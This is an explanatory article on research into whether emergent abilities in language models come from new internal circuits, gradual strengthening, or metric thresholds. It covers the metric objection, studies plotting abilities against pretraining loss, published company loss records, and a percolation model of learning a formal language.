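# Internal evidence on whether emergent language model abilities involve new mechanisms

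## What emergent abilities are, and what would count as a new mechanism

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model processes a very large body of text, so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average cross-entropy of these predictions, where cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. Developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

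Scaling a language model means training it with more parameters, more text or more computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Pretraining loss falls so regularly with scale that researchers can predict a large model's loss from curves fitted to small models. Scores on individual tasks often do not follow such curves. Some stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply, and researchers call the abilities behind them emergent. They disagree about what causes the steep rise. The larger models may have mechanisms that the smaller ones lack, or stronger versions of the same mechanisms. The models may also have improved steadily, with a test too coarse to show it.

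### Sharp scores and the metric objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and most later work uses this definition. Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jump at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Those of Google's LaMDA models do so at about 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters).

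The same ability can emerge at different scales in different models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beats chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size do not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Later studies also use the word "emergent" for abilities that appear during a single training run, where they compare successive checkpoints instead of models of different sizes. In both cases, the onset is the range of scale or training over which performance first rises above chance.

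The definition does not refer to the inside of the model, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) criticises it for this. The best-known objection comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in scores come from the way researchers mark the answers.

Suppose the correct answer to a question has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. Exact match, a metric that gives one point for a perfect answer and nothing for anything else, measures this quantity. Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would repair the answer, and comes to roughly L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

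| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |

As per-token accuracy rises in equal steps, the number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, but exact match stays near zero over the first half of the range and makes more than two thirds of its gain in the last step. Small tests exaggerate this jump. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would score zero about nine times out of ten.

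Multiple-choice questions have short answers, but their scoring also has a cut-off, because the model earns the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.34 while the strongest wrong option falls from 0.36 to 0.32, the score goes from zero to one. A continuous metric, which gives partial credit, would change only slightly. One example is the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer.

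Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. Under token edit distance, the models improved smoothly with size, and with more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. On tasks where LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They also produced a jump on purpose in small networks that compress and reconstruct images. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

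The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. They also state that they have not ruled out real emergent abilities. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, add that token edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where Wei and colleagues had seen sharp rises even with partial credit. However, Wei and colleagues also found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the cross-entropy of the correct answer was already improving in models that still scored near chance.

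A jump in exact match and a smooth curve are therefore equally poor evidence of whether the model has acquired a new mechanism. The calculation above takes the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 as given, and a new circuit that forms gradually could produce that rise. To find out whether one did, researchers have to examine the model's internals.

### What researchers can measure inside a model

Large language models are mostly transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each component in a layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. The two main kinds of component are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier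 token. An MLP transforms the information at a single position.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. A feature is a direction in these activations that represents one recognisable property of the input, such as whether its subject is plural. A circuit is a small set of connected components that by itself reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. The standard example involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After the sequence A B C A B, it finds the first B and predicts C.

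Researchers in this field often use probes and patching. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Patching tests whether the model does use it. In the usual version, which *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measure how much the output changes. The replacement value can also come from another checkpoint. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that patching attention patterns from later in training into an earlier checkpoint brought out an ability there.

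Even a causal test on a finished model doesn't explain why an ability appeared during training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with induction heads in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. If switching off an induction head in the final model removes the ability, this shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to appear. Olsson and colleagues tested the causal role of formation by intervening on it. An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the token before it. The researchers built this contribution directly into the attention computation. One-layer models then learned to exploit repeated context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models gained this ability earlier.

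Such experiments are rare. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all studies that link internal changes to behavioural ones are retrospective. The researchers analyse the finished mechanism, then search for it in saved checkpoints, so they can easily miss an earlier mechanism that did the same job differently.

### Three accounts of an onset

The new assembly hypothesis is that the onset occurs because components form, or connect, into a circuit that did not exist before. The gradual strengthening hypothesis is that the circuit was already working before the onset, but too weakly to show in the score. The thresholded readout hypothesis is that internal progress is steady, but the score does not reflect it until the model passes a cut-off.

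*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a simple model of thresholded readout. Let z = a log s + b be an internal score that grows slowly with scale s, and let the benchmark report 1 if z exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The benchmark result jumps from 0 to 1 when z passes τ, although z itself grows smoothly. Zhao reserves the term "mechanistic emergence" for cases where performance depends on an internal mechanism that differs in kind from the one in small models, and asks for evidence from interventions such as patching.

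Berti and colleagues' survey includes a case of a threshold effect in a real model, though the model was losing an ability rather than gaining one. Elhady and colleagues took Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English, and continued training it on another language without any English data. The model's capacity to tell right answers from wrong ones began to decline immediately, but its chosen answers changed only around step 3,000, when the decline had gone far enough that a different option ranked highest.

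The hypotheses lead to different expectations about a model just before the onset:

| Evidence before the onset | New assembly | Gradual strengthening | Thresholded readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Fail to find the circuit's intermediate results, or find inputs to it that nothing yet uses | Find the intermediate results, faintly | Find them, with accuracy that climbs evenly before and during the onset |
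| Circuits | The later circuit is missing, or its parts exist without the connections between them | The same components and connections already have a small effect on the answer | The circuit already works, and its effect grows at an even rate through the onset |
| Features | Some features that the task needs are absent | The features are present but weak | The features are present and change at an even pace |
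| Patching from a later checkpoint | The ability appears once the patch supplies the missing part, and smaller patches do little | Performance rises roughly in step with the added strength | A continuous metric moves a little with each patch, and exact match moves only near the cut-off |

Real models will fit these cases less cleanly. A successful probe does not rule out new assembly, because the ingredients can be present long before anything connects them. The accounts can also overlap. New assembly and gradual strengthening describe the circuit, while thresholded readout describes how the circuit relates to the score, so an existing circuit that strengthens evenly but is scored by exact match fits both the gradual strengthening and thresholded readout columns. A continuous metric helps check for this. If the bend in the curve disappears under that metric, the threshold explains the sharpness,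 but how the circuit originated is still a separate question.

It is also hard to decide when two circuits are different. The set of components that a circuit search returns can change with the test inputs and with how fine-grained the evaluation is, even when the underlying computation stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes its title from this problem. A longer or shorter list of attention heads at a later checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism. Stronger evidence would be a connection that carries much of the effect after the ability emerges but carried none before.

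### Novelty and speed

People discussing emergence tend to treat "new" and "sudden" as one property. Induction heads make the two easy to conflate because they are both. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the models become much better at using earlier context over the same period.

But a new circuit can also form slowly, even when test accuracy jumps suddenly. In grokking, a small network learns a task such as modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. It soon answers its training examples correctly, fails on unseen ones for a long time, and then abruptly gets those right too. Researchers who tracked the components of the addition circuit found them growing well before the jump. Zhao calls the jump a delayed readout of slow internal change.

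An existing circuit can strengthen quickly. An attention head converts raw scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score. If one relevant token in a 100-token context has score s and the others have score zero, the relevant token receives the weight e^s / (e^s + 99). That is about 0.07 when s is 2, 0.36 when s is 4 and 0.80 when s is 6. If training raises s at a constant rate, a head that already favored the relevant token goes from giving it little weight to giving it most of the weight, without any new part being added. "Gradual" in gradual strengthening therefore describes a difference of degree between the early and the late circuit, and the change can still be quick.

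Existing circuits sometimes change slowly too, which can make it hard to judge whether a mechanism is new. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. The agreement circuits were diffuse early in training and generally became sparser, relying on fewer components. The paper's hypothesis is that the diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for the specialised one. If so, an early checkpoint and a late one could have quite different circuits for the same ability, even though no new circuit appeared at any one moment between them.

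### Emergence as a compressed mechanism

Some researchers think a new circuit is not enough to call an ability emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take their standard from the study of complex systems, where a property is emergent if it allows a shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Their example is fluid dynamics, which predicts the flow of water from a few bulk quantities without tracking the molecules. For a language model, they ask researchers to identify a small set of internal variables that explain the behaviour and make the individual weights and activations irrelevant to predicting it.

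They do not require emergence to be abrupt, since a phase transition is only one of their five signs of it. The others are reorganisation with scale, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and skill that carries over to different tasks. They also apply a stricter standard to language models than to crystals or fluids. A crystal's structure arises from simple, identical parts, whereas training adjusts each of a language model's weights individually on text that is already highly structured. Good performance alone may therefore reflect only what the training put in.

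Krakauer and colleagues make an argument that applies directly to new assembly. A program may do nothing useful until its last component is in place, and then work perfectly. This jump in performance does not make the ability emergent, because someone, or some training process, has only finished the program. Many cases of new assembly could look like this. The induction circuit needs two heads in sequence, and whichever forms last will seem to switch the ability on. By the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, that timing is not evidence of emergence. The finished circuit might still qualify on other grounds, because "repeat what followed last time" is a very short description that holds for any tokens.

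The standard can also exclude real mechanisms. Researchers trained a transformer only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found an internal representation of the board, which looked like the kind of compressed model that Krakauer and colleagues require. A later study described it as a large collection of separate heuristics. Such a collection can be new and can cause the behaviour without being compact, so a model that fails the compression test may still have acquired a new mechanism.

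Berti and colleagues express the standard as three questions: whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit can be used to predict the behaviour without reference to the weights. The first two apply to any of the hypotheses above, and the third belongs to the stricter notion of emergence. Wei and colleagues list 137 emergent abilities, and according to Berti and colleagues, researchers have not yet tested most of them against these questions.

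## Abilities plotted against pretraining loss

Wei and colleagues compared models by size and training compute, but neither determines how much a model has learned. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the example of Meta's LLaMA-13B. It is smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and took less compute to train, but it scores higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law, mathematics and US history. The researchers attribute the higher score to more and better-filtered training text, and therefore compared models by pretraining loss.

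Xia and colleagues had already made a similar comparison in 2022, using checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared the models at equal perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The two measures therefore rank models in the same order, and a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9. At a given perplexity, models of every size made their largest gains on a similar subset of tokens. Perplexity also predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, regardless of model size. Du and colleagues considered this evidence limited because it came from one family of models and part of one collection of tests.

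### Thirty-one training runs

Du and colleagues used the same corpus, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for every model, and varied the number of parameters and the amount of text. The corpus was four parts English to one part Chinese.

The researchers first trained three models on long runs. Two, with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the third, with 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 trillion. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These extra runs were needed because training normally reduces the size of the weight adjustments on a schedule that ends when the run does, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not the best model that the same amount of text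 could produce.

The 12 tests, six in English and six in Chinese, covered trivia, likely continuations of everyday events, reading comprehension, pronoun reference, exam questions, and math word problems. The models answered prompts without further training on the tasks.

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the points from different models fell on the same curve. On the trivia test, for example, the points from two models were indistinguishable near a loss of 2.0. The same was true of the Chinese tests, although the loss was averaged over both languages. On eight of the tests, the correlation between loss and score was between −0.96 and −0.99, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The curves for the 28 smaller models were similar.

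Du and colleagues also read loss and test scores off the published charts for four LLaMA models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Most of those points shared a curve too, but during the first tenth of its training, the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the charts caused this, but had no intermediate checkpoints to test it.

The curves could have differed, because a model's chance of giving a correct answer depends on its loss on that answer, whereas pretraining loss is an average over every token in the corpus. Suppose one token in a thousand requires arithmetic. If the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, a very large improvement, the average falls by only 0.002. Two models could therefore have almost the same pretraining loss and very different arithmetic ability. Since the curves did coincide, models of different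 sizes trained on the same corpus seem to learn things in roughly the same order.

### The onset at a loss of about 2.2

On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start of training. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of Chinese exams), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three long-running models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed gradually as the loss fell further. Before that point, MMLU accuracy stayed around 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

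Du and colleagues proposed a new definition based on this result: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. They express performance, with chance set to zero, as

- f(L), if the loss L is below a threshold η
- 0, otherwise

where f(L) rises as L falls. To connect this to model size, they use a standard scaling law. For a fixed amount of text, a model with N parameters has a loss of L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. Here L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data. The loss reaches the threshold at a critical size of N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

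With illustrative values of L∞ = 1.7, N₀ = 100 million, α = 0.3 and η = 2.2, the critical size is about 1 billion parameters. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, the critical size drops to about 550 million. This could help explain why PaLM beat chance on some tasks at a size where GPT-3 did not, although the two models also differed in training data.

The evidence for the common threshold is fairly weak, because only three of the 31 runs show the rise. None of the 28 smaller models improved much beyond chance on the four late tests, so they support only the flat part of the curve. The four tests also form two pairs, since one maths test is a translation of the other and both exam sets ask similar kinds of question. It is therefore less surprising that their thresholds coincide than it would be for four unrelated abilities.

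Du and colleagues then checked whether the scoring had caused the onset, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument would imply. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics. The probability the model assigned to the correct option showed the same onset. The Brier score was harder to interpret because it had already begun to improve while the loss was still above the threshold.

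With four options, the Brier score is the sum of four squared errors, averaged over the questions, and lower is better. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always gives 0.7 to option A and 0.1 to each of the others, whatever the question, scores 0.12 when A is correct and 1.32 when A is wrong. Since each letter is correct equally often, its average is 1.02. Switching to even guessing would improve its score by 0.27 without any knowledge of the subject. Du and colleagues argue that an early fall in the Brier score therefore need not mean progress on the task, and that before the threshold the models still did no better than the 0.75 of an even guess.

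Less overconfident guessing may also explain some of the smooth improvement that, as noted earlier, replaced LaMDA's jumps under the Brier score.

The two maths tests were not checked in the same way. They are scored by exact match on the final answer, and a solution usually takes several steps, so the metric objection still applies to GSM8K.

### What a common threshold leaves open

The threshold marks when an ability appears in training, but it can't show what changed inside the model, because loss measures the model's outputs. All three hypotheses are consistent with the same plot.

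If new assembly is correct, the parts of a circuit connect at about the same stage of learning in models of every size, when loss reaches 2.2. If gradual strengthening is correct, the circuit already exists at a loss of 2.4, but its effect is too small to notice. Random variation alone moves the score on a test of 10,000 four-option questions by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, which could easily hide the effect of a very weak circuit.

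Thresholded readout, at least in its simplest form, is harder to fit to the exam results. Let m be the model's preference for the correct option, measured as that option's log-probability minus that of each wrong option. The correct option then has a probability of e^m / (e^m + 3), which is 0.25 when m is 0, 0.29 when m is 0.2 and 0.33 when m is 0.4. If m had been growing steadily since early in training, the probability would have risen steadily too, but it stayed flat until the threshold. Any hidden progress on MMLU must therefore have been in information that the model held but did not yet use to choose an answer. On GSM8K, where exact match is the only metric, hidden progress could also have been in the outputs.

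Du and colleagues do not test any of these possibilities. They compare the onset to grokking and suggest that a model may already fit certain patterns well, such as addition, while it still predicts the rest of the corpus poorly. They attribute the late onset on MMLU to the difficulty of its questions. They note that RACE, a reading comprehension test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, and scores on it rise from the beginning. However, RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer. The difference in difficulty does not settle whether models at the MMLU onset are gaining new knowledge or learning to pick the right letter.

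A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out abrupt internal changes either, since many small jumps at different times can average into a smooth decline.

### Models with equal loss and different abilities

The single curve depends on a fixed corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and other researchers have found that it may not hold when those conditions change. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, found that models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), depending on their size and training algorithm. Tay and colleagues found that standard transformers and Switch Transformers, which send each token through only some of their parameters, could also have the same pretraining loss but perform differently after fine-tuning.

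Du and colleagues reply that these studies concern fine-tuned models, whereas their own concerns models that are only prompted. They add that Liu and colleagues' theory applies only when the loss is close to its minimum, and large language models usually stop training well before that. These replies remove most of the conflict over test scores, but loss still doesn't fully describe what a model has learned. Two models that have the same loss but respond differently to the same fine-tuning must already have differed internally. Even runs that differ only in their random seed can reach a similar loss with different abilities.

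The relationship between pretraining loss and ability also depends on the training data. Du and colleagues cite work by Shin and colleagues, who changed the pretraining corpus and found that models with low perplexity were not always good at learning from examples in the prompt. A model trained on text without any computer code can predict that text very well and still be unable to program.

Average loss per token depends on the tokenizer, even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose two models give the same total probability to a document, with a summed loss of 2,000. If one tokenizer splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the average losses are 2.0 and 2.5. The onset at 2.2 is therefore specific to the set-up that Du and colleagues used, and other developers cannot assume the same figure for their own models. Du and colleagues suggest testing different models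 on a shared public text, with a correction for vocabulary size.

Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

Researchers can also predict some test scores without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) modelled scores directly from the training budget. When the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular tests. A power law has no threshold, so if the fit also holds in the range where a model first beats chance, it would be evidence against a sharp bend on those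 tests. A fit that holds only above that range is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues.

### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders could rarely study how abilities varied with pretraining loss in the strongest commercial models, because companies kept their loss figures secret. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Anthropic's on 4 December.

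OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

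Some of the bend could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a possible problem with the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits its code sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that recent models train on more code and so have an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov's measurements on open-weight models suggest that this matters little, because losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly with one another.

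Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the values from Kaplan's charts. They start at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and reach 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. The strongest internal model of November 2026 has a loss of 0.225. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the values.

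To relate loss to ability, Kaplan used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. These are some of the figures for released models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
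| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable than comparisons across the two companies.

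Within each company, the models with the lowest loss are the most capable. According to 机器之心, OpenAI also found that its models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning as the loss falls. This is closer to what Du and colleagues measured, because long written solutions contribute less. But the table also shows large differences in ability between models with similar loss. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

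The loss and the Epoch index also changed pace at different times. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that period, the company's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed with the arrival of reasoning models in mid-to-late 2024, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread that began that year. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR found no matching acceleration on the index.

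Most of the explanation is probably reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, such as correct solutions to maths problems. Companies record the loss before this stage, so it does not reflect what the model gains from it. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore between two models that had nearly the same loss at the end of pretraining and then went through different training. This does not contradict Du and colleagues, who tested models before any such stage and noted that further training can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K.

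Ivanov tried to estimate how much recent progress is not explained by pretraining loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its pretraining loss, with the loss corrected for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the trend remained after accounting for loss. The release date stands in for everything else that changed over those 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. Because the sample contains only reasoning models, the estimate also excludes the initial gain from models like GPT-4o to models like o3.

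The gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows that ability can rise a lot without a comparable change in pretraining loss, but it does not show that reinforcement learning built new circuits. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why the index and the loss show different trends. A model that writes a longer solution can apply the same circuit many more times, check intermediate results and correct mistakes. Its score could then rise a lot with few changes to the circuits themselves. Pretraining loss would be the same whether or not reinforcement learning had built new circuits.

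## Transformers trained on a formal language, and the percolation model

Du and colleagues could identify the pretraining loss at which an ability began to improve, but not what the models had learned at that point, because nobody can list everything that web text teaches. With an artificial language, researchers write the rules and can test whether a model has learned each one. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained small transformers on such a language. The models learned its rules in a fixed order, and several abilities improved soon after the models learned each rule. The researchers then used a theory from physics to predict when one of these improvements would begin.

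### A language with known rules

The sentences come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that each have a probability. Every sentence begins as a subject phrase and a verb phrase. With probability 0.4, the verb phrase becomes a linking verb and a description, as in "the man is tall". With probability 0.4, it becomes a verb, a preposition and an object, as in "the man walked to the building". Otherwise it splits into two verb phrases joined by a conjunction. Those verb phrases can split again, so sentences range from 4 to 75 tokens.

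The grammar produces only a pattern of parts of speech. A second set of rules, the type constraints, determines which words can fill the pattern together. For example, a man can walk, but a telephone can't. Lubana and colleagues call subjects and objects entities. Their main language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among 10 classes. Each of the 1,800 properties in a class is valid for all 90 of its entities, but the training text pairs each entity with only a random 15% of them (270 properties). A model that has learned the classes can also accept the other 85%.

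Descriptive constraints specify which descriptors suit an entity, and relative constraints specify which subjects and objects suit a verb. The language has only 200 verbs, so the relative constraints involve far fewer words. The English words here are only illustrations, and the real tokens have names like "subj5" and "descriptor1496".

The models trained on three tasks:

- **Free generation** (80% of the data): produce any valid sentence.
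- **Unscrambling** (10%): put the shuffled words of a sentence back in order. Wei and colleagues had reported a sharp onset for a similar task in large language models.
- **Conditional generation** (10%): write a valid sentence that contains certain given words.

Each model had two layers with two attention heads per layer, and trained for up to 100,000 steps, each on 128 new sentences. Sentences almost never repeated, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data, unlike in grokking, where the training set is fixed.

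### Three phases of learning

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), the conference version of the paper, call an ability emergent if it meets three conditions:

- performance improves discontinuously on a task that needs the ability;
- several tasks improve in this way at the same time;
- the model learns a regularity of the data at that point, and progress in the ability correlates with learning it.

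This definition is stricter than that of Wei and colleagues. The emphasis on regularities comes from physics, where an order parameter is a quantity that tracks the structure behind a phase transition. Density, for example, distinguishes a liquid from a gas. In the language experiments, the order parameters are the share of generated sentences that follow the grammar and the shares that satisfy each kind of type constraint.

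The models learned the grammar first and were producing grammatical sentences by about step 100. At the same time, they began to put more words in the right place when unscrambling, but they still did poorly on that task and on conditional generation.

At about step 1,000, just as grammaticality first reached its maximum, the share of sentences that satisfied the relative constraints rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. Shortly afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation improved sharply, mostly on sentences that need only the grammar and the relative constraints. Scores on descriptive checks stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among 10 classes.

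Scores on the descriptive constraints began to rise around step 10,000 and eventually reached 30–35%. Scores on the other two tasks again followed shortly after.

The scoring does not seem to have created these onsets. The loss on individual tasks, which is a continuous metric, dropped at the same points. The total loss was much smoother, probably because of averaging. Per-token accuracy, which gives partial credit for unscrambling, also rose suddenly when the models learned the grammar, although its later change was small.

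The curve bent at the descriptive onset, though, rather than jumping. After that, the score grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size took more training than the last. If the model did acquire something new here, it did so slowly. "Discontinuous" is therefore a strong word for the change, and the 2024 version of the definition requires only "nonlinear" improvement.

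Lubana and colleagues argue that the models had inferred the classes and had not just memorised pairs. They estimate that memorisation could have produced a descriptive score of about 15% by step 10,000, and 20% at best. However, a model chooses its own pairs in free generation, so it could in principle score well by repeating memorised ones.

They also made a more direct comparison, of the probabilities the models assigned to three kinds of grammatical sentence: those with pairs from the training data, those with any valid pair, and those with invalid combinations. Sentences with familiar pairs were only slightly more probable than valid sentences in general. When the probability of both suddenly rose, invalid sentences became much less probable. These averages include sentences without any descriptor, but they suggest that the models generalized to valid pairs absent from the training data.

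### How percolation works

Percolation theory studies when scattered links join up into one large connected whole. Here the links form a bipartite graph, with a dot for each entity on one side and a dot for each property on the other. A line connects an entity to a property once the two have appeared together in the model's training data.

Suppose the training text describes a man as walking and as stoic, a lawyer as walking, and a telephone as ringing. The man and the lawyer share a property, so the man's other property probably suits the lawyer too. In the graph, a path of three lines leads from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", but no path leads from "lawyer" to "ring".

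Lubana and colleagues express this with a matrix D, which has a row for each entity, a column for each property, and a 1 for each observed pair. The matrix (DDᵀ)ⁿD then has a non-zero entry wherever a path of at most 2n + 1 lines connects an entity to a property. With n = 1, the example changes as follows:

| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
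| Telephone | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The entry for a stoic lawyer is now positive, although that pair never occurred. The entry for a ringing lawyer would stay zero no matter how large n became.

When there are few lines, most dots belong to small separate clusters and a model can infer very little. To find where this changes, let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties, and p the probability that a line joins a given entity and property. An entity has lines to about p|K| properties, and each of those has lines to about p|E| further entities. Following lines from entities to properties and back therefore multiplies the number of entities reached by about p²|E||K|.

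The search dies out within a small cluster if this factor is below 1, but if it is above 1, the cluster grows to contain a large share of the graph. The threshold is at p = 1/√(|E||K|), where about √(|E||K|) of the |E||K| possible pairs are joined by lines.

For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,025 observed pairs out of 16.2 million possible pairs. Dividing the language into 10 classes doesn't change the total, because each class has a threshold of √(90 × 1,800), or about 402 pairs. If the number of properties quadruples to 72,000, the threshold doubles to about 8,050 pairs. Each training step still covers about as many pairs as before, so the onset should come after twice as many steps.

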